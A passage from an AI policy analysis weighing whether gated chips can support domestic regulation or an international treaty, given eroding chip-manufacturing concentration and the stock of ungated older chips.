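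Timing strengthens the objection. A worldwide mandate is possible because chip manufacturing is concentrated, and Ansari estimates that this concentration could erode by about 2032 in a pessimistic case or 2036 in an optimistic one. In the slower replacement scenarios, gated chips would displace the old ones only after the 2032 date.

The objection isn't decisive for domestic regulation, because a government can require the few companies that own most of the chips to hold licences, and can inspect their data centres. For a treaty, much depends on whether dangerous AI systems will continue to need the newest and largest clusters. If they do, a government with only old chips will fall further behind each year, and gates on new chips could limit what it builds. If 10²⁵ FLOP is enough to build a dangerous system, the ungated chips already in use could supply that compute for many years, and gates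 on new chips would do little to prevent it.
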